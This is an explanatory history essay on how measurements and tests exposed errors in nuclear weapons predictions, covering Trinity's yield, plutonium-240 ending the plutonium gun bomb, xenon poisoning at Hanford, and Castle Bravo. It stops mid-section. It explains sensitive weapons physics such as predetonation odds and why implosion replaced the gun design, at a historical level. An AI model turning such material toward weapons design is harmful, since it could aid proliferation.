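# Surprises revealed only by testing in the history of nuclear weapons

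## How nuclear explosions are predicted and what a test can show

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission), or by both splitting heavy nuclei and joining light ones (fusion). Designers calculate beforehand how large a weapon's explosion will be, and for about half a century after 1945 they could check their calculations by exploding one. Several times, measurements or test explosions showed that designers' predictions were badly wrong. In 1944, measurements on plutonium from a reactor ended work on a plutonium gun bomb, and in 1954 the American test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, although its designers had expected about 6. Other predictions were right the first time. The uranium bomb that an American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima worked, although nobody had exploded a complete one before.

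### The physics

Every atom of an element has the same number of protons in its nucleus, but the number of neutrons can vary, and atoms with different numbers of neutrons are different isotopes. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 both have 92 protons, but uranium-238 has three more neutrons. Isotopes of an element are almost identical chemically, but their nuclei can behave very differently. *The Atomic Bomb* (Nagamiya, 2026) recounts that the physicist Niels Bohr recognised that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Plutonium-239, which reactors make out of uranium-238, also splits readily.

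When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus breaks into two lighter ones and releases about 2.5 new neutrons on average, along with tens of millions of times as much energy as burning one molecule does. The new neutrons can split more nuclei. If each split, or fission, causes more than one other, the chain reaction grows exponentially. An explosion's yield is the energy it releases, which physicists express in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tons) of TNT.

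An explosion of one kiloton takes roughly 1.4 × 10²³ fissions. In an idealised chain reaction that doubles at every step, a single neutron leads to that many fissions in about 77 doublings, and the last doubling releases half the energy. Meanwhile, the heat blows the material apart, which stops the chain. If it stops three doublings early, the explosion releases an eighth of the energy. Yields are hard to predict in large part because a small error in the predicted timing causes a large error in the predicted yield.

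Some nuclei also split without any neutron striking them. This spontaneous fission releases neutrons at random moments, and one of them may start the chain reaction before the bomb has finished bringing its material together. In such a predetonation, the material flies apart after releasing little energy. Designers call any nuclear explosion that falls far short of its expected yield a fizzle.

Fusion joins light nuclei, chiefly those of deuterium and tritium, the heavy isotopes of hydrogen. These nuclei repel one another electrically and fuse only at temperatures of many millions of degrees. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets those temperatures from a fission explosion (the primary), which sets off a separate fusion stage (the secondary).

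All the calculations use two kinds of measured quantity, cross sections and equations of state. A cross section measures how likely a given nuclear reaction is. Physicists write it as the area of an imaginary target, in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) or millibarns, and it changes with the isotope and the energy of the incoming particle. An equation of state relates a material's pressure, density and temperature, and determines how much a shock wave compresses a metal. Laboratories can reproduce only part of the range of conditions inside a nuclear explosion.

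### From measurements to a predicted yield

To make a prediction, theorists put such data into a model, which is a set of equations for how neutrons spread and how materials flow. Solving the equations gives a yield, and repeating the calculation with the inputs varied across their margins of error gives a range of yields.

At Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first bombs, people did much of this work by hand. Lewis (2021), in *Trinity by the Numbers*, describes a group that grew to 25 human computers with desk calculators, many of them scientists' wives or members of the Women's Army Corps, and a room of IBM punched-card machines in use from spring 1944. The machines simulated implosion, the method of using conventional explosives to compress fissile material into an explosive state. Each pass of a card deck through the machines advanced the simulation by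 one small time step. Operators followed the shock wave from the explosive into the core and back, and did the calculation by hand whenever the wave crossed from one material into another, because that part was too complicated for the machines. The laboratory used the results to estimate efficiency (the share of the fissile material that would split) and, from that, yield.

A prediction made this way can go wrong in its data, in its model or in its computation.

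Early estimates of uranium's fission cross section show how nuclear data can be wrong. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. They took its fission cross section for fast neutrons to be 10 barns, whereas the modern value is 1.2, so their estimate of the material needed was far too small. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Mark Chadwick, 2021) traces the 10-barn figure to a Paris measurement on natural uranium that counted every kind of encounter between neutron and nucleus, not fission alone. A measurement by Merle Tuve in Washington, already published, implied about 0.4 barns, which was too low. James Chadwick, then Britain's leading nuclear physicist, noticed the conflict, suspected that Tuve's figure was also wrong, and started new measurements at Liverpool.

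By 1945 experimenters had reduced uncertainties in the nuclear data, which had often exceeded 25–50%, to less than 5–10% in many cases. But many of the wartime uranium measurements were higher than today's values because they shared unrecognised systematic errors. Early estimates of the critical mass, the amount of material that just sustains a chain reaction, were still close to the final ones. Mark Chadwick attributes this to luck, because the cross sections had been too high and the number of neutrons per fission too low, and the errors cancelled. An accurate prediction is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the inputs were right.

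A model fails when it omits or misdescribes something that happens in the real device. Better data can't correct this, because the error is in the equations. Omissions are dangerous when nobody has noticed them. The theorists at Los Alamos simplified on purpose to get answers in time. They knew that their first methods for calculating implosion handled strong shocks poorly, and they worked to fix this.

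Computation fails when the arithmetic is too coarse for the equations. The first implosion problem took three months on the punched-card machines, and later ones took about three weeks. Operators had no time to repeat whole problems, so they corrected errors only in the leading digits. Lewis reports that the designers of the procedure had made it insensitive to small mistakes. This was a sensible compromise, but it does not protect against time steps or geometry that are too crude.

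Faster computers have not removed the problem. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) still lists uncertain inputs and approximations that introduce error as features of nearly all computed results. A National Academies review of how the American laboratories assess their weapons cites physical processes that the codes model "crudely or not at all" and too little computing power to guarantee that a calculation has converged.

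### The ladder of evidence

Full-scale explosions are the last and most expensive check. They follow a series of cheaper checks, each closer to the complete device than the one before.

The most basic tests measure a property of a material, such as a cross section, the number of neutrons per fission, or the density of a metal under pressure. These measurements can be precise and can rule out a design, as the plutonium measurements of 1944 did. They provide the inputs to a calculation but don't show whether the calculation combines them correctly.

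Experimenters can then test the whole set of nuclear data at once in a critical assembly, where they bring fissile material close to a chain reaction and compare its behaviour with theory. The two can agree even when the data contain errors that cancel out, and the material is cold and still, unlike in an exploding bomb. Los Alamos began to receive enough enriched uranium and plutonium for such work only in late 1944 and 1945, so most of the design work relied on the basic cross sections.

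Non-nuclear explosive experiments show how the material moves. The laboratory ran hundreds of them on implosion. The last, led by the physicist Edward Creutz on 14 July 1945, two days before the nuclear test, used a full-scale copy of the test bomb that lacked only the plutonium. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, reports that the data at first suggested the implosion would be too weak. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, reanalyzed the data within hours and concluded that the bomb would most likely work. Such an experiment can show whether the compression is fast and even, although the data can be misread, as they were here at first. It involves no chain reaction, so the yield still has to be calculated.

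Only a full-scale test includes every process that occurs in the device, whether or not anyone has thought of it. But one test gives a single result from one device under one set of conditions, and the yield alone does not show what caused it. A low yield could come from a weak implosion or from a chain reaction that started early. For this reason the experimenters at the first test measured, among other things, the interval between the firing of the first and last detonators, the delay before the first gamma rays and the rate at which fissions multiplied. They had also rehearsed in May with about 100 tons of TNT. A stray electrical signal set off the charge a quarter of a second early and they lost data, but the rehearsal exposed the fault before the nuclear test in July.

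### Trinity

The first nuclear explosion, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. By then Los Alamos had two designs. One was a uranium bomb with gun assembly, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. The other was a plutonium implosion bomb, which had become the laboratory's main effort in the summer of 1944.

The gun bomb was used in war without a full-scale test. Its designers had tested every component and confirmed the nuclear part with criticality experiments, and there was enough uranium for only one bomb. Much more could go wrong with implosion. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the implosion test, wrote that most of the laboratory's leaders thought it essential because of the "enormous step" from experiments and theory to a practical device. He added that a failure over enemy territory would have lost the element of surprise and might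 have left the enemy a large amount of recoverable plutonium.

The size of the explosion was very uncertain. According to the laboratory's own history, available as Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the planners worked with yields of 100 to 10,000 tons, made safety provisions for up to 20,000, and as late as 10 July put the most probable yield at 4,000. Bets in a pool on the yield covered an even wider range, with Edward Teller choosing 45,000 tons. Science Musings (1992), which draws on the historian Richard Rhodes, lists bets of 8,000 for Bethe and 300 for Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, though the laboratory's history puts Oppenheimer's at 200. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, chose about 1,000, and in an interview in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* admitted having "absolutely no confidence in the physicists' calculations" of the yield.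 Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, which he picked because the low numbers were all taken.

These bets are poor evidence about the theory because they reflected mood as well as calculation. A guess of 200 tons was in effect a bet that the device would fizzle. The planners' figure of 4,000 tons is better evidence, and the explosion was about five times as large. The laboratory's history describes its estimates as conservative, so the gap probably reflects doubt that everything would work as designed more than any new physics.

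The exact size of the gap depends on what the yield was, and that took much longer to settle. No instrument reads yield directly. Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed, saw them shift about two and a half metres, and estimated 10 kilotons. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, shows that this was a lower bound, since it left out much of the energy that the fireball radiated away. The British physicist Geoffrey Taylor worked from photographs of the growing fireball, using

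$$E = K\rho\,\frac{R^5}{t^2}$$

where $E$ is the energy, $\rho$ the density of the undisturbed air, $R$ the radius of the blast wave at time $t$, and $K$ a number that depends on how hot air stores heat. The fifth power is unforgiving. Mone and Seshadri (2024), in *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test*, remeasured the photographs and found that a difference of 2.3 metres in one radius moved the answer by about 3 kilotons. $K$ roughly doubles across the range of air properties that Taylor thought likely.

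The laboratory's main method was radiochemistry, the chemical analysis of radioactive debris. If a sample contains the products of $F$ fissions and $P$ unsplit plutonium atoms, the efficiency is $F/(P+F)$. Multiplying the efficiency by the number of plutonium atoms in the bomb and the energy per fission gives the yield. This works only if the fission products and plutonium settled out of the fireball in the same proportions as the explosion left them. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the efficiency calculated from the 1945 samples varied by about 20% from one sample to the next. The Geiger tubes of the day were also unstable, and the most useful fission products decayed within months, so nobody could measure them again later.

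| Estimate | Basis | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi, 1945 | Paper scraps in the blast wave | 10 |
| Taylor | Photographs of the fireball | 16.8 |
| Official figure, 1945 | Radiochemistry and other methods | 18.6 |
| Official revision, 1963 | 1945 data, with help from two 1946 tests | 21 |
| Selby and colleagues, 2021 | New analysis of glass from the site | 24.8 ± 2 |

The latest figure is based on a stable decay product, which can still be measured. Radioactive zirconium from the explosion decayed into molybdenum inside the glass that the fireball made from desert soil, raising the share of certain molybdenum isotopes by a few hundredths of a percent. Modern mass spectrometers can detect an increase that small. Selby and colleagues measured thirteen samples and argue that their figure should replace the official one, which the National Security Archive (2024) still gave as 21 kilotons.

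The planners' figure of 4 kilotons is far too low by any of these values. But when a measured yield has an error of 10 or 20%, a prediction that differs from it by that much may have been correct, so the difference can't be counted as a surprise. Castle Bravo's yield was two and a half times the prediction, a difference much too large for errors of that size to explain.

### Known uncertainties and unknown unknowns

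Before Trinity, Bethe recalled, the staff kept asking themselves whether they had overlooked a slip in some minor point. This worry differed from a known uncertainty, such as the one in the fission cross section of uranium-235, which Oppenheimer gave in a 1942 letter to Peierls as about 2 barns, give or take 0.5. Because he knew which quantity was in doubt and roughly by how much, a theorist could calculate the resulting uncertainty in the yield, and an experimenter knew what to measure. Whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere also became a known uncertainty once Teller raised the question in 1942, and Bethe and Emil Konopinski answered it by calculation.

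An unknown unknown is a factor that affects the result but that nobody has thought to include in the model. Error bars don't account for it, because they cover only the uncertainties people have identified. A designer can discover one by accident in a laboratory or by thinking harder about what the model leaves out. Otherwise, it is discovered in the explosion itself.

How often did nuclear weapon designers learn something from measurements and explosions that their calculations had missed, and could they have found it sooner by reasoning better from the data they already had? What does the answer imply for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that set out to design new weapons without full-scale tests?

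## Plutonium-240 and the end of the plutonium gun bomb

### The plan for Thin Man

When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, it expected to build both its uranium and plutonium bombs as guns. Carr writes that gun assembly looked simpler to engineer than the alternatives and far more certain to work. The plutonium gun was called Thin Man, after President Roosevelt according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. By March 1944 the laboratory had a model ready for trials with B-29 bombers. In the laboratory's official history, the chapter *Technical Review to August 1944* describes the plutonium gun as the main focus of the gun work, with implosion at first only a standby.

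Thin Man was harder to build than the uranium gun. Its designers expected plutonium to give off more stray neutrons than uranium, so they wanted its pieces to meet faster, at a speed close to the limit of ordinary gun design. The staff knew why speed mattered. *New Weapons Laboratory Gives Birth to the "Gadget"* recounts that Oppenheimer's assistant Robert Serber warned the first arrivals, in lectures in April 1943, that a stray neutron could cause predetonation.

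Some of the stray neutrons come from impurities. Plutonium emits alpha particles (helium nuclei), and an alpha particle that strikes an atom of a light element can knock out a neutron. Chemists could reduce this source by removing the light elements, but *The Taming of Plutonium* (Martz, Freibert and Clark, 2021) calls the purity that the gun required almost unheard of. Other stray neutrons come from spontaneous fission of the plutonium itself, which chemical purification cannot reduce.

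Physicists had known about spontaneous fission for only a few years. Enrico Fermi suggested it might occur, the Berkeley chemist Willard Libby looked for it in 1939 without success, and a year later the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak found it in natural uranium. By 1943, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), bomb designers had recognised it as a possible cause of predetonation. A research plan from the laboratory's first weeks that spring, reproduced by Mark Chadwick, lists spontaneous fission among the things to measure.

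### Counting rare fissions

Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist who had worked with Fermi in Rome and had fled Mussolini's anti-Semitic laws, led the effort to measure plutonium's rate of spontaneous fission. *Emilio Segre' Leads the Research on Spontaneous Fission*, an anniversary article from Los Alamos, describes how his group began the work at Berkeley. Their plutonium was made in a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, by firing deuterium nuclei at uranium. By 24 June 1943 they had found that it underwent no more than 18 spontaneous fissions per gram per hour, a rate low enough for a gun bomb.

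The detectors recorded more counts by day than by night because the daytime lighting knocked electrons loose in the apparatus. They were so sensitive that the group at first suspected some cellos in the next room of producing the false counts, but leaving a flashlight on at night made the difference disappear.

In June 1943, at Oppenheimer's invitation, Segrè's group moved to Los Alamos and set up in an old cabin in Pajarito Canyon, 14 miles from the main laboratory and its radiation. Word had just arrived from occupied Paris that polonium, which the laboratory also planned to use in the bomb, fissioned spontaneously at a high rate. Los Alamos physicists thought the reported rate was too high and blamed impurities. Still, a similar rate in plutonium might have ruled it out as a bomb material, and the laboratory's governing board agreed to give Segrè whatever facilities the work needed.

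The Los Alamos report LA-490, since released by the laboratory, describes how the physicists counted fissions. They spread a thin film of plutonium on a platinum disc inside a gas-filled chamber. When a nucleus split, its fragments left a trail of electric charge in the gas, which an amplifier turned into a pulse ten to twenty times as large as the pulse from an alpha particle. But there were so many alpha particles that several arriving together could pass for a fission. An early sample of about 20 micrograms emitted some 2.7 million of them a minute. At 18 fissions per gram per hour, the same sample would produce one real fission in about four months.

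Segrè's group therefore built amplifiers fast enough to register the alpha pulses separately. Otto Frisch suggested covering the samples with metal screens full of small holes, which stopped the alpha particles that left at shallow angles and would have made the largest pulses. The apparatus ran on batteries inside closed metal boxes to keep out electrical disturbances, and boron shielding absorbed the slow neutrons that cosmic rays produce. With these precautions, the physicists could expect to count for months without recording a false fission.

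The first important result came in December 1943, when Segrè found that cosmic rays accounted for part of the problem in uranium. Without them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the pieces of a uranium bomb could come together more slowly than the designers had thought, and the uranium could be less pure.

### How plutonium-240 forms in a reactor

The plutonium for bombs would come from reactors, because a cyclotron could make only traces. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist whose Berkeley group had discovered plutonium, warned that reactor plutonium might be different, because some of the plutonium-239, if exposed to neutrons for long enough, was likely to absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240. This would increase the danger of predetonation.

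When a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. The plutonium remains in the uranium fuel, where neutrons continue to hit it. Many of these neutrons split the nucleus they hit, but sometimes a nucleus captures a neutron without splitting and becomes plutonium-240.

Let $\phi$ be the intensity of the neutrons, $t$ the time that the uranium spends in the reactor, and $\sigma_{238}$ and $\sigma_{239}$ the cross sections for capture in uranium-238 and plutonium-239. As long as the reactor uses up only a small part of either material, the numbers of atoms $N$ are approximately

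$$N_{239} = N_{238}\,\sigma_{238}\,\phi t, \qquad N_{240} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,N_{238}\,\sigma_{238}\,\sigma_{239}\,(\phi t)^2 .$$

Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{N_{240}}{N_{239}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma_{239}\,\phi t .$$

Plutonium-240 takes two neutron captures to make, so its amount grows with the square of the exposure. Doubling the uranium's time in the reactor doubles the plutonium-239 and quadruples the plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 doubles. Segrè's cyclotron plutonium had been exposed to comparatively few neutrons and contained very little plutonium-240. The low fission rate measured in June 1943 was correct for that sample, but the bombs would use plutonium with a different composition.

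The anniversary article reports that several researchers argued at the time that even 1% of plutonium-240, if it fissioned readily, would make predetonation much more likely. They still needed a sample from a reactor to find out whether it did.

### The sample of April 1944

The first sample of reactor-made plutonium reached Los Alamos on 5 April 1944. According to Grant (2021) in *Atomic number 94*, a chronology from the laboratory, it came from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the experimental Clinton reactor had been running since the previous November. Segrè's group found that it fissioned spontaneously far more often than plutonium made in a cyclotron. The Nuclear Museum attributes the difference to its higher concentration of plutonium-240. Wartime secrecy kept the discovery out of journals, and *Discovery of Isotopes of the Transuranium Elements* (2012) notes that a later publication credited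 the first observation to a private communication from Owen Chamberlain, George Farwell and Segrè.

Some accounts give the wrong reactor. Brown and Borovina (2021), in *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System*, write that the unexpected fission rate appeared in plutonium from the B reactor at Hanford, Washington, and Martz and colleagues also refer to plutonium from Hanford. The plutonium could not have come from there, because the B reactor did not start until late September 1944, two months after the laboratory had abandoned the plutonium gun. Both Grant and Morgan (2021), in *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels*, date the first Hanford plutonium at Los Alamos to February 1945. The confusion may have arisen because Hanford was the planned source of the bomb material.

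Nagamiya makes a larger error by giving the plutonium-240 content as about 18–20%. LA-490 lists measured values from later samples. Clinton plutonium that had been put back into the reactor for a second irradiation contained about 0.12%, and ordinary production plutonium from Hanford contained about 1.1%. None of the ordinary reactor samples contained as much as 2%. The report gives a spontaneous fission rate of about 1.66 million per gram per hour for pure plutonium-240. At 18% plutonium-240, the April sample would have shown about 300,000 fissions per gram per hour, more than 16,000 times the limit from June 1943. The April sample's content is uncertain, but it came from the Clinton reactor's first five months of operation and probably contained less than the 0.12% in the twice-irradiated plutonium. Plutonium from civil power reactors, where fuel stays for years, can contain 20% or more,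 which may be the source of the mistaken figure.

Segrè's group also had to show that plutonium-240 was responsible. They compared nineteen samples and found that the fission rate per gram of plutonium rose in proportion to the exposure, as it should for an isotope that forms by two successive captures. They also checked other isotopes. Plutonium-238 splits even more often than plutonium-240, but reactor plutonium contained so little of it that it contributed less than 1% of the fissions. A sample of americium-241 produced three fissions in the whole observation period.

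### Why a gun was too slow

Although spontaneous fission is rare, the higher rate was serious because stray neutrons can start a chain reaction while a bomb is still bringing its material together. The average number of such neutrons that appear during assembly, $n$, is the rate at which they appear multiplied by the assembly time.

Divide that time into $k$ short, equal intervals. The chance that no such neutron appears in a given interval is about $1 - n/k$, and the chance that none appears in any of them is $(1 - n/k)^k$. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches

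$$P(\text{no stray neutron}) = e^{-n}.$$

This is the zero term of the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The following values of $n$ are invented and do not describe any real weapon.

| Situation | $n$ | Chance of no stray neutron |
|---|---|---|
| Gun, expected fission rate | 0.2 | 82% |
| Same gun, rate five times higher | 1 | 37% |
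| Same gun, rate five times higher again | 5 | 0.7% |
| Assembly a thousand times faster than in the second row | 0.001 | 99.9% |

At the expected rate, the imaginary gun fails about one time in five. A fivefold increase makes it fail nearly two times in three, and a second fivefold increase makes it practically useless. The third row is relevant because the Clinton sample had received a lighter exposure than was planned for Hanford. Physicists could use the scaling law to predict, before any Hanford plutonium existed, that it would be much worse.

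A real calculation is more complicated because spontaneous fission releases neutrons in small bursts, many neutrons escape or get absorbed without starting a chain reaction, and a neutron that arrives near the end of assembly does less harm than one that arrives early. The dependence on rate and time is still exponential.

To lower $n$, the designers could reduce the neutron rate or shorten the assembly time. Chemical purification could not lower the rate, because plutonium-240 and plutonium-239 are the same element. Separating them would have taken another enormous plant like those separating uranium isotopes at Oak Ridge. Brown and Borovina write that in 1944 Los Alamos discussed shortening the assembly time with either a gun faster by orders of magnitude or implosion. Thin Man was already near the limit of gun design, which left implosion.

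### The decision of July 1944

Segrè's results raised doubts in the spring, and further measurements confirmed them by July. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. According to Atomic Archive, an implosion weapon seemed unlikely to succeed at that point. On 7 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, a new timetable, with small implosion weapons due in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well. Groves was more confident of having a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945, and one or two more by the end of that year.

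Oppenheimer then reorganised the laboratory around implosion. Morgan writes that he broke up the old ordnance and experimental physics divisions. One new division studied the physics of the weapon, another developed the explosives for implosion, and a third turned both types of bomb into weapons that aircraft could deliver. Morgan dates this to the spring of 1944, which would put it before the decision that prompted it. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith (1961), in *Manhattan District History*, place it in August, and Grant's chronology gives June to August.

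The laboratory was already working on implosion, the backup that plutonium-240 made essential. The physicist Richard Tolman had proposed it in 1942, to little interest, and Seth Neddermeyer had led a small group of experimenters on it. In the autumn of 1943 theorists realised that implosion could compress solid metal as well as bring it together quickly. On 28 October the governing board voted to strengthen the programme, and by the end of the year it had as high a priority as the gun. This growth had little to do with plutonium-240. The programme was still in trouble, because photographs of test implosions showed jets of material running ahead of the rest. Some people hoped the jets were optical illusions.

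Much of the work on Thin Man was useful elsewhere. Engineers had thoroughly tested the fast gun by August, so the slower uranium gun, which the United States later used without a full-scale test, met no new basic difficulties. The chemists had nearly reached their purity targets when implosion made most of those targets unnecessary. Martz and colleagues quote a memorandum of 4 August reminding the staff that plutonium still needed to be fairly pure for metallurgical reasons.

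### How much of this was a surprise

Historians often describe this episode as a complete surprise. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein disagreed in *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission* (2007), a short correction to an obituary of Chamberlain. He argued that physicists had expected high rates of spontaneous fission but were surprised by how much plutonium-240 reactor plutonium contained.

Before anyone had observed plutonium-240, Seaborg had warned that it was likely to form in a reactor, and several researchers had suggested that it would probably fission spontaneously. According to the official history, the designers expected a high neutron background in plutonium and then discovered "a still higher" one. Physicists in 1944 could therefore explain Segrè's counts without proposing a new physical process.

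But "high" covers a very wide range. Bernstein compares plutonium-240 with uranium-238, which fissions spontaneously about 25 times per gram per hour. Plutonium-240 does so more than 60,000 times as often. A designer who expected plutonium-240 to behave like uranium-238 would have seen no reason to abandon the gun design.

Niels Bohr and John Wheeler had explained in 1939 why spontaneous fission happens. A nucleus must stretch before it can split, and stretching takes more energy than the nucleus has. Quantum mechanics nevertheless gives it a small chance of passing through this energy barrier. The chance depends exponentially on the barrier's height and width. If the exponent is 90, an error of 10% in it changes the predicted rate by a factor of $e^9$, or about 8,000. Theorists in 1944 could therefore suspect plutonium-240, but they could not calculate its fission rate accurately enough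 to tell whether it would ruin the gun bomb.

The amount of plutonium-240 was easier to calculate, but the calculation required knowing how readily plutonium-239 captures neutrons. During the same period, experimenters at Los Alamos discovered that this capture was significant while investigating oddities in their fission measurements. LA-490 shows how much the calculation depended on such data. In its first printed version, theory matched the measured growth of plutonium-240 only with a correction factor below the range the physicists had estimated. After Fermi and Samuel Allison suggested changes, the physicists, who by then knew the result they were trying to reproduce, revised the calculation and came within 1% of the measurement. The revised text calls the agreement "closer than one has a right to expect".

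The April measurement also could not distinguish the share of plutonium-240 from its fission rate. Counting fissions in mixed plutonium gives only the product of the two, so a small amount of a very active isotope produces the same count as a larger amount of a less active one. Physicists needed a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, to separate the two quantities, and those results came later. Bernstein may be right about what people expected, but he offers no wartime estimate of either quantity, and the first count could not have shown which one they had underestimated. The distinction did not matter for Thin Man, since predetonation depends only on the product.

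Scientists already knew they had to measure plutonium's spontaneous fission rate, but they were surprised by how high it was. They discovered this in a laboratory sample fifteen months before the Trinity test, without a nuclear explosion. If nobody had measured the rate, they would probably have discovered the problem in 1945, when a bomb fizzled after Hanford had spent months making the plutonium.

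Better reasoning might have brought the discovery forward a little. The Clinton reactor first ran on 4 November 1943, so a suitable sample could have arrived at most five months earlier, and in practice much less, because the uranium needed time in the reactor and the plutonium then had to be extracted. The laboratory could also have given more weight to Seaborg's warning and moved people to implosion sooner, but either way it would still have needed the measurement.

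### Xenon at Hanford

The Manhattan Project had a similar surprise two months after it abandoned Thin Man. The B reactor at Hanford first sustained a chain reaction late on the evening of 26 September 1944. Operators raised the power, but within hours it began to fall on its own. The reactor had stopped within about a day. It ran again after some hours, but then its power fell again.

The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms when iodine-135, a common fission product, decays. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons several thousand times as readily as uranium-235 does, which removes them from the chain reaction. Iodine-135 has a half-life of just under seven hours, so the xenon took hours to build up. After the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed with a half-life of about nine hours, and the chain reaction could start again.

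Well before the start-up, Wheeler, who by then was working with the chemical company DuPont on the Hanford reactors, had worried that some fission product might absorb enough neutrons to poison a reactor. As with plutonium-240, someone had foreseen the kind of problem but not its size. Wheeler could not have predicted how badly xenon-135 would affect the reactor, because nobody had measured how strongly it absorbs neutrons. When the B reactor faded and revived, the timing pointed him to xenon-135.

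Earlier experience had been misleading in both cases, for related reasons. Cyclotron plutonium had been exposed to too few neutrons to contain much plutonium-240. The earlier reactors ran at much lower intensity than the B reactor, so they produced too little xenon for its effect to be noticeable. The xenon effect became obvious only when the full-sized plant ran at substantial power, whereas a speck of plutonium had been enough to show that Thin Man would not work.

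The B reactor survived because it had spare capacity. Nagamiya credits the design of the production reactors to Eugene Wigner's group in Chicago and their construction to DuPont. The physicists planned about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers, who were used to leaving a margin for trouble in chemical plants, insisted on about 500 more, which some of the physicists thought wasteful. The engineers had not known about xenon-135 when they added the channels, but filling them with fuel gave the chain reaction enough extra neutrons to overcome it. Thin Man had no comparable margin, because its design already required close to the highest speed a gun could achieve.

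## Castle Bravo: why the yield exceeded the prediction

On 1 March 1954, the Los Alamos hydrogen bomb tested in Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 6. For decades, the usual explanation was that they had overlooked a nuclear reaction in lithium-7, an ingredient of the fuel. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project and the Quest*, call that explanation false and write that the real cause may never be fully understood. Contrary to many accounts, the designers had considered such a large yield possible. Eleven days before the test, they reported a calculated upper limit of 15 megatons.

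### Four tests and their forecasts

Bravo was the first test in Operation Castle, a series of six nuclear explosions in the Marshall Islands in the spring of 1954. The United States had already exploded a thermonuclear device, Mike, in 1952, with a yield of 10.4 megatons. Mike's fuel was liquid deuterium, and the equipment that kept it cold made the device far too heavy for an aircraft to carry. Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, which is solid at room temperature. Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, notes that Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel.

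*Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) describes Bravo as an experiment to gather data for later weapons. It had more instruments around it than any other Castle device. Some of them recorded the explosion through long vacuum pipes that ran to a bunker on the next island, so the device had to stand on the reef, whereas most of the others floated on barges.

For each test, the designers gave a most probable yield with upper and lower limits. Task Group 7.1's *General Concept of Operation Castle (Revision #1)*, a planning paper from the summer of 1953, warned that the limits were "not absolute" and told experimenters to set their instruments for a wide range. The table compares the forecasts in the February 1954 schedule, and the revised forecasts made after Bravo, with the measured yields in the official history *Castle Series, 1954* (Martin and Rowland,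 1982).

| Test and local date | Forecast before Bravo (megatons) | Forecast after Bravo (megatons) | Measured yield (megatons) | Measured yield divided by first forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo, 1 March | 6 | – | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo, 27 March | 4 | 8 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Union, 26 April | 3–4 | 5–10 | 6.9 | 1.7–2.3 |
| Yankee, 5 May | 8 (for another device) | 9.5 | 13.5 | Not comparable |

Sources differ slightly on how far Bravo exceeded its forecast. *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test* (Pierce, 2024) quotes the National Security Archive, which also gives 6 megatons as the planners' estimate. Bates and Chadwick write only that the yield was roughly twice what the calculations had predicted.

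Yankee's yield can't be fairly compared with its first forecast because Los Alamos changed the device. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, the original device was already assembled at the test site when Bravo's success made its design obsolete. Alvin Graves, the scientific director of the tests, and William Ogle, who led the scientific task group, cancelled it. Graves explained that it might have produced the largest American explosion ever and that there was no longer enough reason to set it off. The replacement exceeded its own forecast by about 40%.

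The other two Castle tests yielded less than predicted. Nectar, a smaller device of a different kind, produced 1.69 megatons against a forecast of 1.8. Koon, from the new weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, fell far short of its forecast.

If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors were independent, Bravo, Romeo and Union would all exceed their predicted yields one time in eight, which would not be unusual. The size of the errors is harder to attribute to chance, since all three yields were around twice the forecast or more. One laboratory designed all three devices using similar methods and much of the same data, so a single mistake could have made every forecast too low.

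Bravo's result quickly improved the forecasts for later tests. Martin and Rowland list changes in predicted yields among Bravo's effects on the rest of the series. The forecasters doubled their figure for Romeo, and the measured yield was about 1.4 times the new forecast; it would have been about 2.8 times the old one. Union's yield fell within its revised range, although by then the forecasters may have learned from Romeo as well. They made these corrections within weeks, before anyone had measured the lithium-7 reaction properly. They knew from Bravo that their predictions were too low, and could raise them without knowing the cause.

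### The lithium-7 account

About 7.6% of natural lithium is lithium-6, and the rest is lithium-7. Separating the two isotopes is expensive, so the United States had a strong interest in fuel that would work with a lot of lithium-7. Bravo's fuel contained both.

Lithium is useful in a hydrogen bomb because neutrons turn it into tritium during the explosion. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the products are helium and tritium:

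$$n + {}^{6}\mathrm{Li} \rightarrow {}^{4}\mathrm{He} + {}^{3}\mathrm{H} + 4.8\ \mathrm{MeV}$$

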